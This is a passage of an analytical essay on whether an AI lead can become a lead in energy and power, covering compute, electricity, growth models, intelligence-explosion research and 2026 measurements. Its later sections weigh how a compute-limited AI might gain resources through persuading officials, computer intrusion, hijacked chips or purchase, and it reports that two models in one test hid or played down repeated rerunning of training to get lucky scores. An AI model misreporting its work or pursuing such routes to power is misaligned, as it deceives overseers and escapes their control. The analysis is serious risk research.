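The calculation also treats algorithms and compute as independent, which they may not be. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods work better in larger training runs. In his hypothetical example, a method improves efficiency by only 10 percent at 10^20 operations but fourfold at 10^25. A developer with few chips would benefit less from copying such a method, and might never discover it because it would look useless in small experiments. Some of the sixfold annual gain may therefore come from larger training runs.

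More compute also speeds up the search for better methods, though less than proportionally. Parrack thinks a 3.5-fold lead in compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast. He argues that the American lead would matter even if Chinese models were just as good, because the United States could run nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces. But he warns that the American lead in quality could disappear suddenly if China stole the models or the methods behind them. Stolen models would still need chips to run on, so theft would remove much less of the American lead in the number of copies it can run.

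### Will electricity become the limit?

The American lead comes from chips, so China's larger electricity supply would become important if the United States could no longer power the chips it buys. OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China, and Elon Musk has predicted that China will have far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because it is adding electricity quickly. Both build data centres in the United States and would benefit from faster permits.

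Maryam Cope's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, measured in AI output per joule. This is almost the same formula as Leslie White's *E* × *T*. Cope argues that the supply of power already limits how quickly anyone can add compute. She expects export controls to become an extra cost rather than an absolute barrier as China learns to build large clusters of weaker chips. Her main evidence that power could limit training is a warning from ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability". But she doesn't estimate how much compute the United States has lost to power shortages, and judging by the figures for Horinger, Chinese developers are short of chips.

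Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre and found that a one-year delay would cost its owner $543 million, about 5.5 percent of its value, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost $441 million. They conclude that getting power sooner matters more to a company than paying less for it. In 2023, new American power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid, compared with less than two years between 2000 and 2007. A new data centre in northern Virginia may wait up to seven years for a connection. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and many of their parts come from China.

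Yet the paper's figures also support the opposing view. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, its 100-megawatt data centre would spend about $75 million a year on electricity and, by its estimate, earn nearly $200 million a month. An owner with such margins can pay several times the usual price for power, and many already avoid the grid by installing gas turbines on site, which can save a year or more. SpaceX's first Colossus site uses about 460 megawatts of turbines, and OpenAI started the first phase at Abilene, with 147 megawatts, in 13 months. The paper estimates that a typical American data centre takes 24 months from approval to first operation, compared with 42 in Germany.

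Researchers at Epoch AI made a similar argument in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). The grid may also have more spare capacity than the queues suggest, because utilities build it for the few hours of the year when demand is highest. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated that the existing American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if the new users cut their consumption by an average of 0.25 percent over the year. At 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, that would power about 70 sites the size of Colossus 2.

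Both solutions have limits. Manufacturers can't immediately produce more turbines, even for more money, and one of the largest, GE Vernova, has sold its entire output through 2028. On-site gas power also becomes hard to manage at sites that need several gigawatts. Norris and colleagues compared total supply with total demand but did not check whether power lines could carry the electricity to each new site. So far, the shortage has mostly caused delays and extra cost, and the United States has still kept its lead in compute.

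The time between a chip's delivery and its first use would be the best evidence on which side is right. American operators usually receive their chips at the end of construction, so few now sit idle. Electricity would have become the limit if chips piled up in warehouses while buildings waited for a grid connection, but chips would still be the limit if sites with power stood empty while their owners waited for Nvidia chips. Prices would help confirm the answer, because a power shortage should raise the price of sites with a grid connection, while a chip shortage should raise the price of chips.

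China's lead in electricity would need a different test, because its data centres can already get more power than their chips can use. If Chinese factories made many times more chips and China's compute grew just as fast, while American companies waited for grid connections or moved their new sites to the Gulf, China would start to gain on the United States despite having worse chips. The chip forecasts suggest this is unlikely before 2028.

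## Growth models: whether a lead in AI can become a lead in energy

China's extra electricity has done little for its AI so far, because China is short of chips. But the leader in AI might use it to build factories and power plants faster than anyone else, and so gain the energy lead that the sufficiency claim requires. No country has tried this, so the evidence consists of growth models and early measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development.

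### How the larger economy could pull away

In the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, Davidson (2025) considers whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone. Davidson uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can automate both mental and physical work.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between them never changes. Davidson expects AGI to change this pattern, because a country could then turn its output into more labour by building chips and robots. The extra labour would produce more output to spend on chips and robots, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

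He illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. It describes an economy whose growth rate is always *k* times its size, so an economy twice as large grows at twice the rate. Here are two economies that start at sizes 1 and 0.5, with *k* = 0.02 and time in years:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Ratio |
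|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 40 | 5 | 10% | 0.83 | 6 |
| 49 | 50 | 100% | 0.98 | 51 |

Most of the divergence comes in the last few doublings. The larger economy takes 25 years to double the first time, 12.5 years the second time and about six the third. In year 50 the equation gives it infinite output, so the equation must fail before then. How far ahead the leader gets depends on how fast an economy can grow before it runs into physical limits. Davidson thinks one country would end up with nearly all output only if output doubled every couple of years. He finds it plausible that the most advanced technology could double both mental labour and physical infrastructure within weeks.

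A limit on total output would also make the lead temporary. If no economy could grow beyond 50, the larger one would reach that limit in year 49 and the smaller one in year 99.

The equation is about output, and a lead in output may not mean an equally large lead in energy. If the leader got ten times as much output as its rival from each unit of energy, its 51-fold lead in output would require only about five times as much energy.

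### Trade, suppliers and copying

Under the equation, the United States falls further behind if all the other countries trade freely with one another, because they then form a single economy three times its size. With *k* = 0.02 and starting sizes of 0.75 and 0.25, the rest of the world is 21 times as large as the United States after 60 years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

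Davidson thinks the United States could pass half of world output if it leads in AI. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. The American share is 25 percent and can't itself grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, it would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which is a share of 73 percent. The precedent is weak, because Britain started from a small share and never came close to half. Davidson's other route doesn't require this growth, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

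Such a country or bloc would still depend on foreign suppliers, especially for chips. Davidson replies that if a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would keep its share of world output and could recover quickly. An economy that doubles every year recovers from such a loss in about 19 months, while one that doubles every 30 years takes 48 years. The leader might also get a favourable trade deal by threatening to stop trading, or it could withdraw from trade gradually.

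But there is no reason to expect equal losses. Suppose the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output and loses two-thirds of that because it has to reinvent Dutch chip-printing machines. If the others lose only a third, the leader is left with 20 units and they have about 27, which puts the leader below the threshold.

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting other countries' technology, and developers can copy AI even faster. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a single graph of how performance rose with computing time made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train on a model's outputs, hire spies, or buy a robot and take it apart.

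Davidson expects that, by default, American companies would spread the technology themselves. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so AI companies would earn a lot by selling their AI's advice to, for example, a German manufacturer. German factories would then produce the first advanced robots, and those robots would build more robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop such sales. He can imagine this if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the state, or if the United States and its allies extended their chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries.

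How much copying helps depends on how quickly the leader is growing. A follower that reproduces everything a year late is only 2 percent behind if output doubles every 30 years. It has half the leader's output if output doubles every year, and about a four-thousandth if output doubles every month. In the twentieth century, followers copied fast enough to close gaps, but if growth sped up, copying would have to speed up too. AI might help followers copy faster, but it could also make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would know them.

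Finally, a successful bloc might split. If 51 of 100 equal actors can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, so anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the bloc. Davidson answers that people take such risks in coups, that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, that AI might make promises enforceable, and that a government can stop part of its own country from splitting off. The last reply applies only to a single country, which would first have to reach half of world output on its own. Allies already have that share between them, but they would need a shared ideology, enforceable promises or a willingness to take the risk, and nobody yet knows how to build an AI that makes treaties binding.

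Davidson deliberately leaves out war. But a country that sees itself falling behind has its best chance of stopping the leader if it acts early. In the table, the leader's economy is three times the size of the other country's in year 25 and 51 times in year 49. If the country that is behind has nuclear weapons, it could threaten the leader's power plants and chip factories long before then.

### Energy from space

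Less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth, but that is still about 10,000 times the energy people use. Solar panels that convert 20 percent of the sunlight and cover 1 percent of the Earth's surface would produce about ten times humanity's 2015 energy use. They would cover about five million square kilometres, however, and nearly all land belongs to somebody. Energy in space is unclaimed, and a country that captured a hundred-thousandth of the sun's output would have more than 200 million times as much energy as humanity used in 2015.

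Davidson separates two effects of a race for these resources, which can increase a country's share or make its existing lead permanent. Suppose a country with 90 percent of world output takes 90 percent of the solar system's energy. Its share has not grown, but it no longer has to fear that others will catch up once technology stops improving, because they have nowhere left to expand.

The grab creates a lead only if the front-runner takes more than its share. If a country with 60 percent of world output took everything, it would go from a modest majority to almost total control of energy. A head start could have that effect if equipment in space could copy itself. If a country's solar collectors doubled in number every month, a one-year head start would give it about 4,000 times as many as a rival with the same equipment. If they doubled every ten years, the same head start would give it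 only 7 percent more.

Davidson does not say which case is more likely. Rivals would see the launches and understand what was at stake. He suggests that the leader might reassure them by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth, but they would have to trust that promise for as long as the leader held nearly all the energy. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, though nobody has had the means to break it on this scale. Davidson's factor of a billion assumes that there is enough raw material to build the collectors.

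### Improving AI without more chips

Both arguments depend on a large initial lead. AI could produce one quickly by improving its own algorithms, since new algorithms can run on existing chips, while power plants take years to build. Researchers call the extreme version a *software intelligence explosion*, in which better AI finds better algorithms faster and faster with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson thinks the first company to automate AI research could gain a temporary lead this way, but would then have to secure it, for example by buying most of the world's AI chips. So even he treats better software as a way to get more compute, and does not expect it to replace compute for long.

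The main objection is that research takes experiments as well as thinking, and experiments use chips. The effect of extra thinking depends on how well it can replace experiments. The table below holds experiments at 1 while thinking increases. Research effort equals the smaller of the two inputs with no replacement, their harmonic mean with weak replacement, the square root of their product with partial replacement, and their average with full replacement.

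| Thinking | No replacement | Weak | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 32 | 500.5 |

With weak replacement, even unlimited thinking can only double research effort. Economists measure replaceability with the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, which is 0, 0.5, 1 and infinity in the four columns. Whenever *σ* is below 1, more thinking can raise research effort only up to a limit.

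Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this with the fact that new ideas get harder to find. In their model, the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

*θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*,

where *F* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. If *φ* is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. *λ* is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. Once AI can do the thinking, algorithms that are twice as good let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

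If *φ* is 0.5 and *λ* is 0.8, full replacement produces an explosion, because the percentage growth rate of *A* rises by about 23 percent each time *A* doubles. With partial replacement, the growth rate falls by about 7 percent per doubling. With weak replacement or none, research effort eventually stops growing, and the growth rate then falls by 29 percent per doubling. In general, an explosion requires *φ* + *λ* to exceed 1 if *σ* is above 1, and *φ* alone to exceed 1 if *σ* is below 1. Whitfill and Wu find the second condition implausible, because it would mean that a constant number of human researchers is enough for an explosion.

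Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, so how much the companies increased compute per employee should show how easily compute replaces researchers. This gave a *σ* of 2.6, which allows an explosion. They then assumed that research progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and these experiments get more expensive as models grow. That version gave a *σ* of −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and rules out an explosion.

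Neither estimate is reliable. The sample has only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. In the first version, *σ* fell from 2.6 to 0.9, just below the threshold, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

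The second version also assumes that AI is no better than people at predicting from small experiments what will work in large models. If AI were better at this, it would need fewer large experiments and the ceiling would rise. Methods that look useless at small scale, like the one in Davidson's hypothetical example, limit how much the ceiling could rise this way.

Chips also limit how much research AIs can do, because the AIs run on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour, data, and the compute for experiments and training. If one developer has nine times as many chips as another and equally good algorithms, it can run nine times as many AI researchers and experiments. A software explosion at both would therefore widen the gap. It would help a compute-limited AI only if that AI found better methods first and kept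 them secret.

### Measurements from 2026

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI needs fewer experiments than people do. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model or person only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

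An H100 running at full power for 40 hours uses 28 kilowatt-hours, and a 2.3-fold saving reduces that to 12. But Jaffe and Sherburn did not count the computing the model used to think. Their result therefore suggests that thinking can partly replace experiments, and provides little evidence about whether research as a whole needs less electricity.

The best models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn entered this trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better choice of experiments alone leads to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call the substitution naive, and their own data also give reason for caution, because the models' final scores, regardless of how quickly they reached them, have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. AI is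 matching the experts' results much sooner but is not pulling ahead of them nearly as fast. The problems also gave quick, clear feedback, which much research does not.

The most detailed evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR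 includes other companies' models.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the evidence most needed to test the software route.

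If experiments do hold research back, AI must already be speeding up Anthropic's staff a great deal. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that capabilities depend on both software and training compute, so doubling overall progress requires software progress to be two to three times as fast. She then uses the square-root rule, under which tripling research effort takes nine times as much labour if experiments stay constant. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates a roughly tenfold increase in labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly estimates that staff who did everything four times as fast would speed up AI progress by only 1.75 times.

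But the experiments probably did not stay constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In his formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise fourfold, progress is four times as fast, but the rise in labour alone would make it only 2.1 times as fast. After accounting for the extra chips, Tadepalli estimates that AI contributed less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that training compute did not explain the faster progress, but training compute does not include the compute that researchers use for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, much of Anthropic's acceleration required more chips and electricity, and a compute-limited AI could not reproduce that part.

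AI also still has trouble doing research without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, as much chip time as 75 *TasteVal* attempts. Each model had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and hid or played this down in their reports.

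The test covered a single invention, and newer models have come out since. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which seemed to know the published method already, did better but still fell short of it, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as having one. This fits with METR's finding, because AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be ten times as fast, and no further improvement on the 90 percent would help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this constraint, in which tasks that only people can do hold back all the others until AI learns to do them too.

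### How fast factories and power plants could double

Even an AI that had solved its research problems would need machines to capture more energy. If machines can build all the parts of new machines and put all their output into doing so, their number doubles in

0.69 × *p*,

where *p* is the time a machine takes to produce another like it. (The 0.69 is ln 2, and the formula ignores wear.)

Davidson puts the world's productive capital, such as factories, machines and power plants, at about $400 trillion, and estimates that it could double in about one year soon after AGI. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so if people stopped consuming and invested everything, *p* would be 3.6 years and capital would double in two and a half. Even without consumption, a one-year doubling requires capital to become about two and a half times as productive as today. If half of output went to consumption,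 capital would have to be five times as productive. That seems achievable if robots work day and night and AI improves the designs. Doubling every month would require about 30 times today's productivity even without consumption. Physics does not forbid such speeds, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its mass in a few days, but an economy also has to make things like chips and transformers.

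The energy needed to make solar panels also limits how fast their number can grow. A panel takes roughly a year to produce as much energy as was used to make it, depending on its design and the amount of sunshine. If all the energy from panels went into making more of them, their number could double in about eight months at best, however many robots were available. To double the number every month, manufacturers would have to cut the energy used per panel to about an eighth of its current level.

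Actual growth has been much slower. China's electricity generation increased about eightfold between 2000 and 2025, doubling roughly every eight years. The world's solar capacity doubled from one to two terawatts between 2022 and 2024, but the rest of the economy supplied the glass, silicon and labour. A small industry that draws on a large economy can grow much faster than that economy.

The slowest essential input would limit growth, just as experiments can limit research. Robots that doubled in number every month would soon run out of electricity if they had to wait as long for transformers and grid connections as American data centres do now. A country that already has the factories and can approve construction quickly might therefore gain more from AGI than the country that invents it. Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence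 needed a massive industrial buildout.

A country needs a long head start to gain a large energy lead, unless machines multiply very quickly. Suppose a country with a sixth of the world's energy begins doubling its supply every year while everyone else doubles theirs every ten years. It overtakes the rest of the world combined after about two and a half years and has ten times as much after a little more than six. If the others copy its methods after one year and then grow equally fast, its supply never exceeds about 37 percent of their combined supply. Even with a three-year head start, it ends up only 30 percent ahead of them.

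Davidson also asks whether a single company could do this, and considers it unlikely but plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. He supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months before a competitor catches up. In that time its capital would grow to $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world has, if it doubled every month, but only to $1.7 trillion if it doubled every year. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling unlikely, but he later added that very fast doubling is more plausible because AI would be far more capable after a software explosion than when it first reached AGI.

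Starting small is less of a handicap than it seems, because an owner with $1 billion of self-copying machines needs only ten more doublings than one with $1 trillion to reach the same size. Those take ten months if the machines double monthly, or ten years if they double yearly. Keeping control of the machines is harder. Factories and power plants are large and easy to find, and as Davidson notes, a government would have strong reasons to intervene before a company's industrial strength could become military power.

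## Experiments and incidents: what AI achieves with little energy

A compute-limited AI might avoid the slow and conspicuous work of building power plants by directing resources that others own, as Cortés did with his allies' soldiers. It could invent something people want, persuade people, break into their computers, buy what it needs, or make decisions that people delegate to it. Directing resources in these ways can take very little energy, so electricity should rarely be the main obstacle. Experiments and incidents from 2026 suggest several other obstacles.

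### The energy cost of an AI task

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use to answer questions and carry out tasks. The estimates for a short chatbot answer differ by a factor of 100. Some count only the chips, while others include the rest of the server and the cooling, and the models vary greatly in size. Bahi adjusted the figures to cover the same equipment and took the median of the most comparable estimates for each task. The last column of the table shows how long a human brain, at 20 watts, could run on that energy.

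| Task | Watt-hours | Range | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chatbot answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 minute |
| Answer after extended reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 minutes |
| One task delegated to an AI agent | 150 | 60–290 | 7.5 hours |
| One developer's coding agents for a day | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 4.5 days |

An *agent* is an AI model that uses tools and works through many steps without a person directing each one. The figures for agents are the least certain, because they come from two people's records of their own use and from rough estimates of energy per word. But even at 290 watt-hours per task, a one-megawatt site could run more than 80,000 tasks a day.

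These figures leave out training. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 2.7 days on a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 chips and uses about 65 gigawatt-hours, as much energy as 430 million delegated tasks. Spread over a billion such tasks, training would add 65 watt-hours to each, but over only a million it would add 65 kilowatt-hours, far more than the energy used to run the task. Experiments before the final run add to the total.

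An actor that rents a model, or downloads one that its developer has released, can achieve a lot with little energy of its own, but only because someone else has already used a great deal to train it. To get a model better than everyone else's, the actor would itself have to supply the energy for training or discover a much more efficient method.

### Invention

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts from neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 for $116.28, or $2.33 per calculation. Several more of its answers seemed wrong at first because the experts' own solutions contained errors.

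The researchers also published how many *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write, each agent used. Over the 50 problems, GPT-6 Astra wrote 0.92 million tokens, read 2.93 million new ones and reread 33.55 million. Bahi's database includes one analyst's estimates of the energy this takes, at 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens written, 390 per million newly read and 39 per million reread. The total is

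0.92 × 1,950 + 2.93 × 390 + 33.55 × 39 ≈ 4,250 watt-hours,

or 85 per problem. The estimates are not specific to GPT-6 Astra, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. An expert who worked for eight hours would use about 800 watt-hours of food energy. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 85 watt-hours cost about 0.6 cents, so electricity makes up well under 1 percent of the $2.33. A small actor would run out of money long before it ran out of power.

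Running a weaker model for longer probably does not make it match a stronger one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which anyone can download, processed 27 times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra and solved 27 of the problems. Claude Opus 5.5 processed almost six times as many tokens as Astra and solved 46.

AI agents have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, but Chandra and colleagues note that these agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. The 50 problems apply known methods to new cases, and someone had already decided that each was worth solving. In the researchers' experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems, and when a problem proves too hard, they seldom find an easier one that is just as interesting.

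A calculation also gives its owner little power until somebody builds something with it. Enriching the uranium for the atomic bomb took far more energy than the physicists' thinking did. An AI that designed a better engine would need a factory to make it, and the factory's owner could demand most of the profit or copy the design. Pure software inventions don't need a factory, but they are the easiest to copy.

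### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against several kinds of expert in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy question from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

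The AI's advantage came from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

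This advantage takes very little energy. A typical conversation had six exchanges, and six short answers at 0.34 watt-hours each use about 2 watt-hours. A person who chats for 14 minutes, the median length, uses about 23 watt-hours. A million such conversations would take about two megawatt-hours of electricity, but also more than 230,000 hours of other people's time.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence. But the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or about £2 for each ten-minute conversation, which was roughly ten times the extra donation the AI raised.

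*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and then accepting it. A paid experiment guarantees that participants receive the message. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion without that guarantee.

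Researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the covert arguments would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect.

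Because most people rarely talk about basic income, only a third of those with the covert version of the chatbot had seen its arguments after five weeks. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40 percent still never saw the arguments. On a scale of three questions, the covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. Missed exposure explains only part of this gap. If the whole covert effect came from the 60 percent who saw the arguments, it was about 0.06 in that group, a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. The open conversation was entirely an argument about basic income, which the covert version mentioned only in passing.

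The timing also favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the open conversation's effect faded by the same proportion, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 standard deviations, close to the covert effect. The topics and participants differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that neither method would change many minds for long without repetition.

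The evidence that AI persuades people outside experiments is weaker still. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies can use persuasive AI, but that there is no sign of it working in the real world. Simon (2026) also thinks, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that influence is harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. Successful covert persuasion would be hard to notice, so a lack of known cases is only modest evidence against it.

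A compute-limited AI would have to persuade only a few people if they could provide what it needed. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one official. If help from any one of ten officials is enough, it succeeds 97 percent of the time. If it needs five particular officials to agree, it succeeds only about 0.2 percent of the time, and any who refuse may warn the others. Rules that require several people to approve an important decision therefore protect against persuasion even when no individual can resist it reliably. None of these experiments tested officials or asked people to make a large sacrifice.

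### Computer intrusion

Software flaws can let an outsider use other people's computers or read their information. The number of flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November (KIberblick, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026), compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 by another count. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI. A thousand tasks delegated to AI use about 150 kilowatt-hours, costing about $11, so energy does little to limit the search for flaws.

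Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws that attackers were newly found to be using with the number newly recorded. This ratio fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026, and KIberblick reports that it has stayed at about 1.4 percent. Attackers used flaws found by AI no more often than others, with 14 of 1,061, or 1.3 percent, in use.

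If the total number of flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share, they exploit twice as many. So far, the number of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the total. In the first half of 2026, it was 10 percent higher than in the previous six months, while the number of recorded flaws was 45 percent higher. Google, which counts far fewer cases, found 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher (Greig 2026, *Google*). Attackers often start using a flaw months after its discovery, so these figures may not yet show the full effect of the surge in recorded flaws.

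Repairs are much slower than discovery. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses AI to look for flaws in other organisations' software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. The project had added nearly 12,000 findings since September and recorded only 15 more fixes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a higher share fixed by the end of the month, with 629 of 5,087 flaws patched. The two counts probably cover different sets of findings.

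Many findings are also duplicates or not real flaws. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Someone has to check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else, and then every user has to install it. An AI that looks for flaws to exploit can skip most of that work.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in hours, which would probably have taken a human weeks, according to Carrier Management (2026).

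Intrusion is better suited to stealing secrets or causing damage than to acquiring a large and lasting supply of compute. An intruder can keep stolen designs, and it can use stolen passwords until the owner changes them. But it can use hijacked chips only until the owner notices, because they are still in the owner's building and run on the owner's power. An AI running on thousands of hijacked chips would also slow down the work their owners bought them for, which would make it easier to find.

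### Purchase

Buying resources is slower than stealing them, but sellers have a reason to keep supplying them. According to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November, Anthropic, founded in 2021, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that sum would buy about 12 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity, more than China generated in 2025.

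This is the clearest case of AI capability turning into control over physical resources, but the commitments make it look more impressive than it is. Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is $68 billion a year, or about 0.06 percent of world output. The commitments equal 13 years of revenue at that rate, so Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing or raises more money. A contract for computing power also gives the buyer much less control than ownership would, because the supplier still runs the building and a government can stop the sale.

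When a resource is scarce, its sellers can take much of the profit. Anthropic had customers for its product but too little compute to serve them, so it had to buy more from other firms. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts.

An AI's owner can keep making a large profit only while the AI can do something that others cannot, because competition lowers prices. If an AI solves a physics problem for $2.33 and sells the answer for $100, the profit pays for about 42 more problems, so the business could grow very quickly. But once anyone can buy the same model, competitors will offer the answer for $90, then $50, and eventually not much more than it costs to produce.

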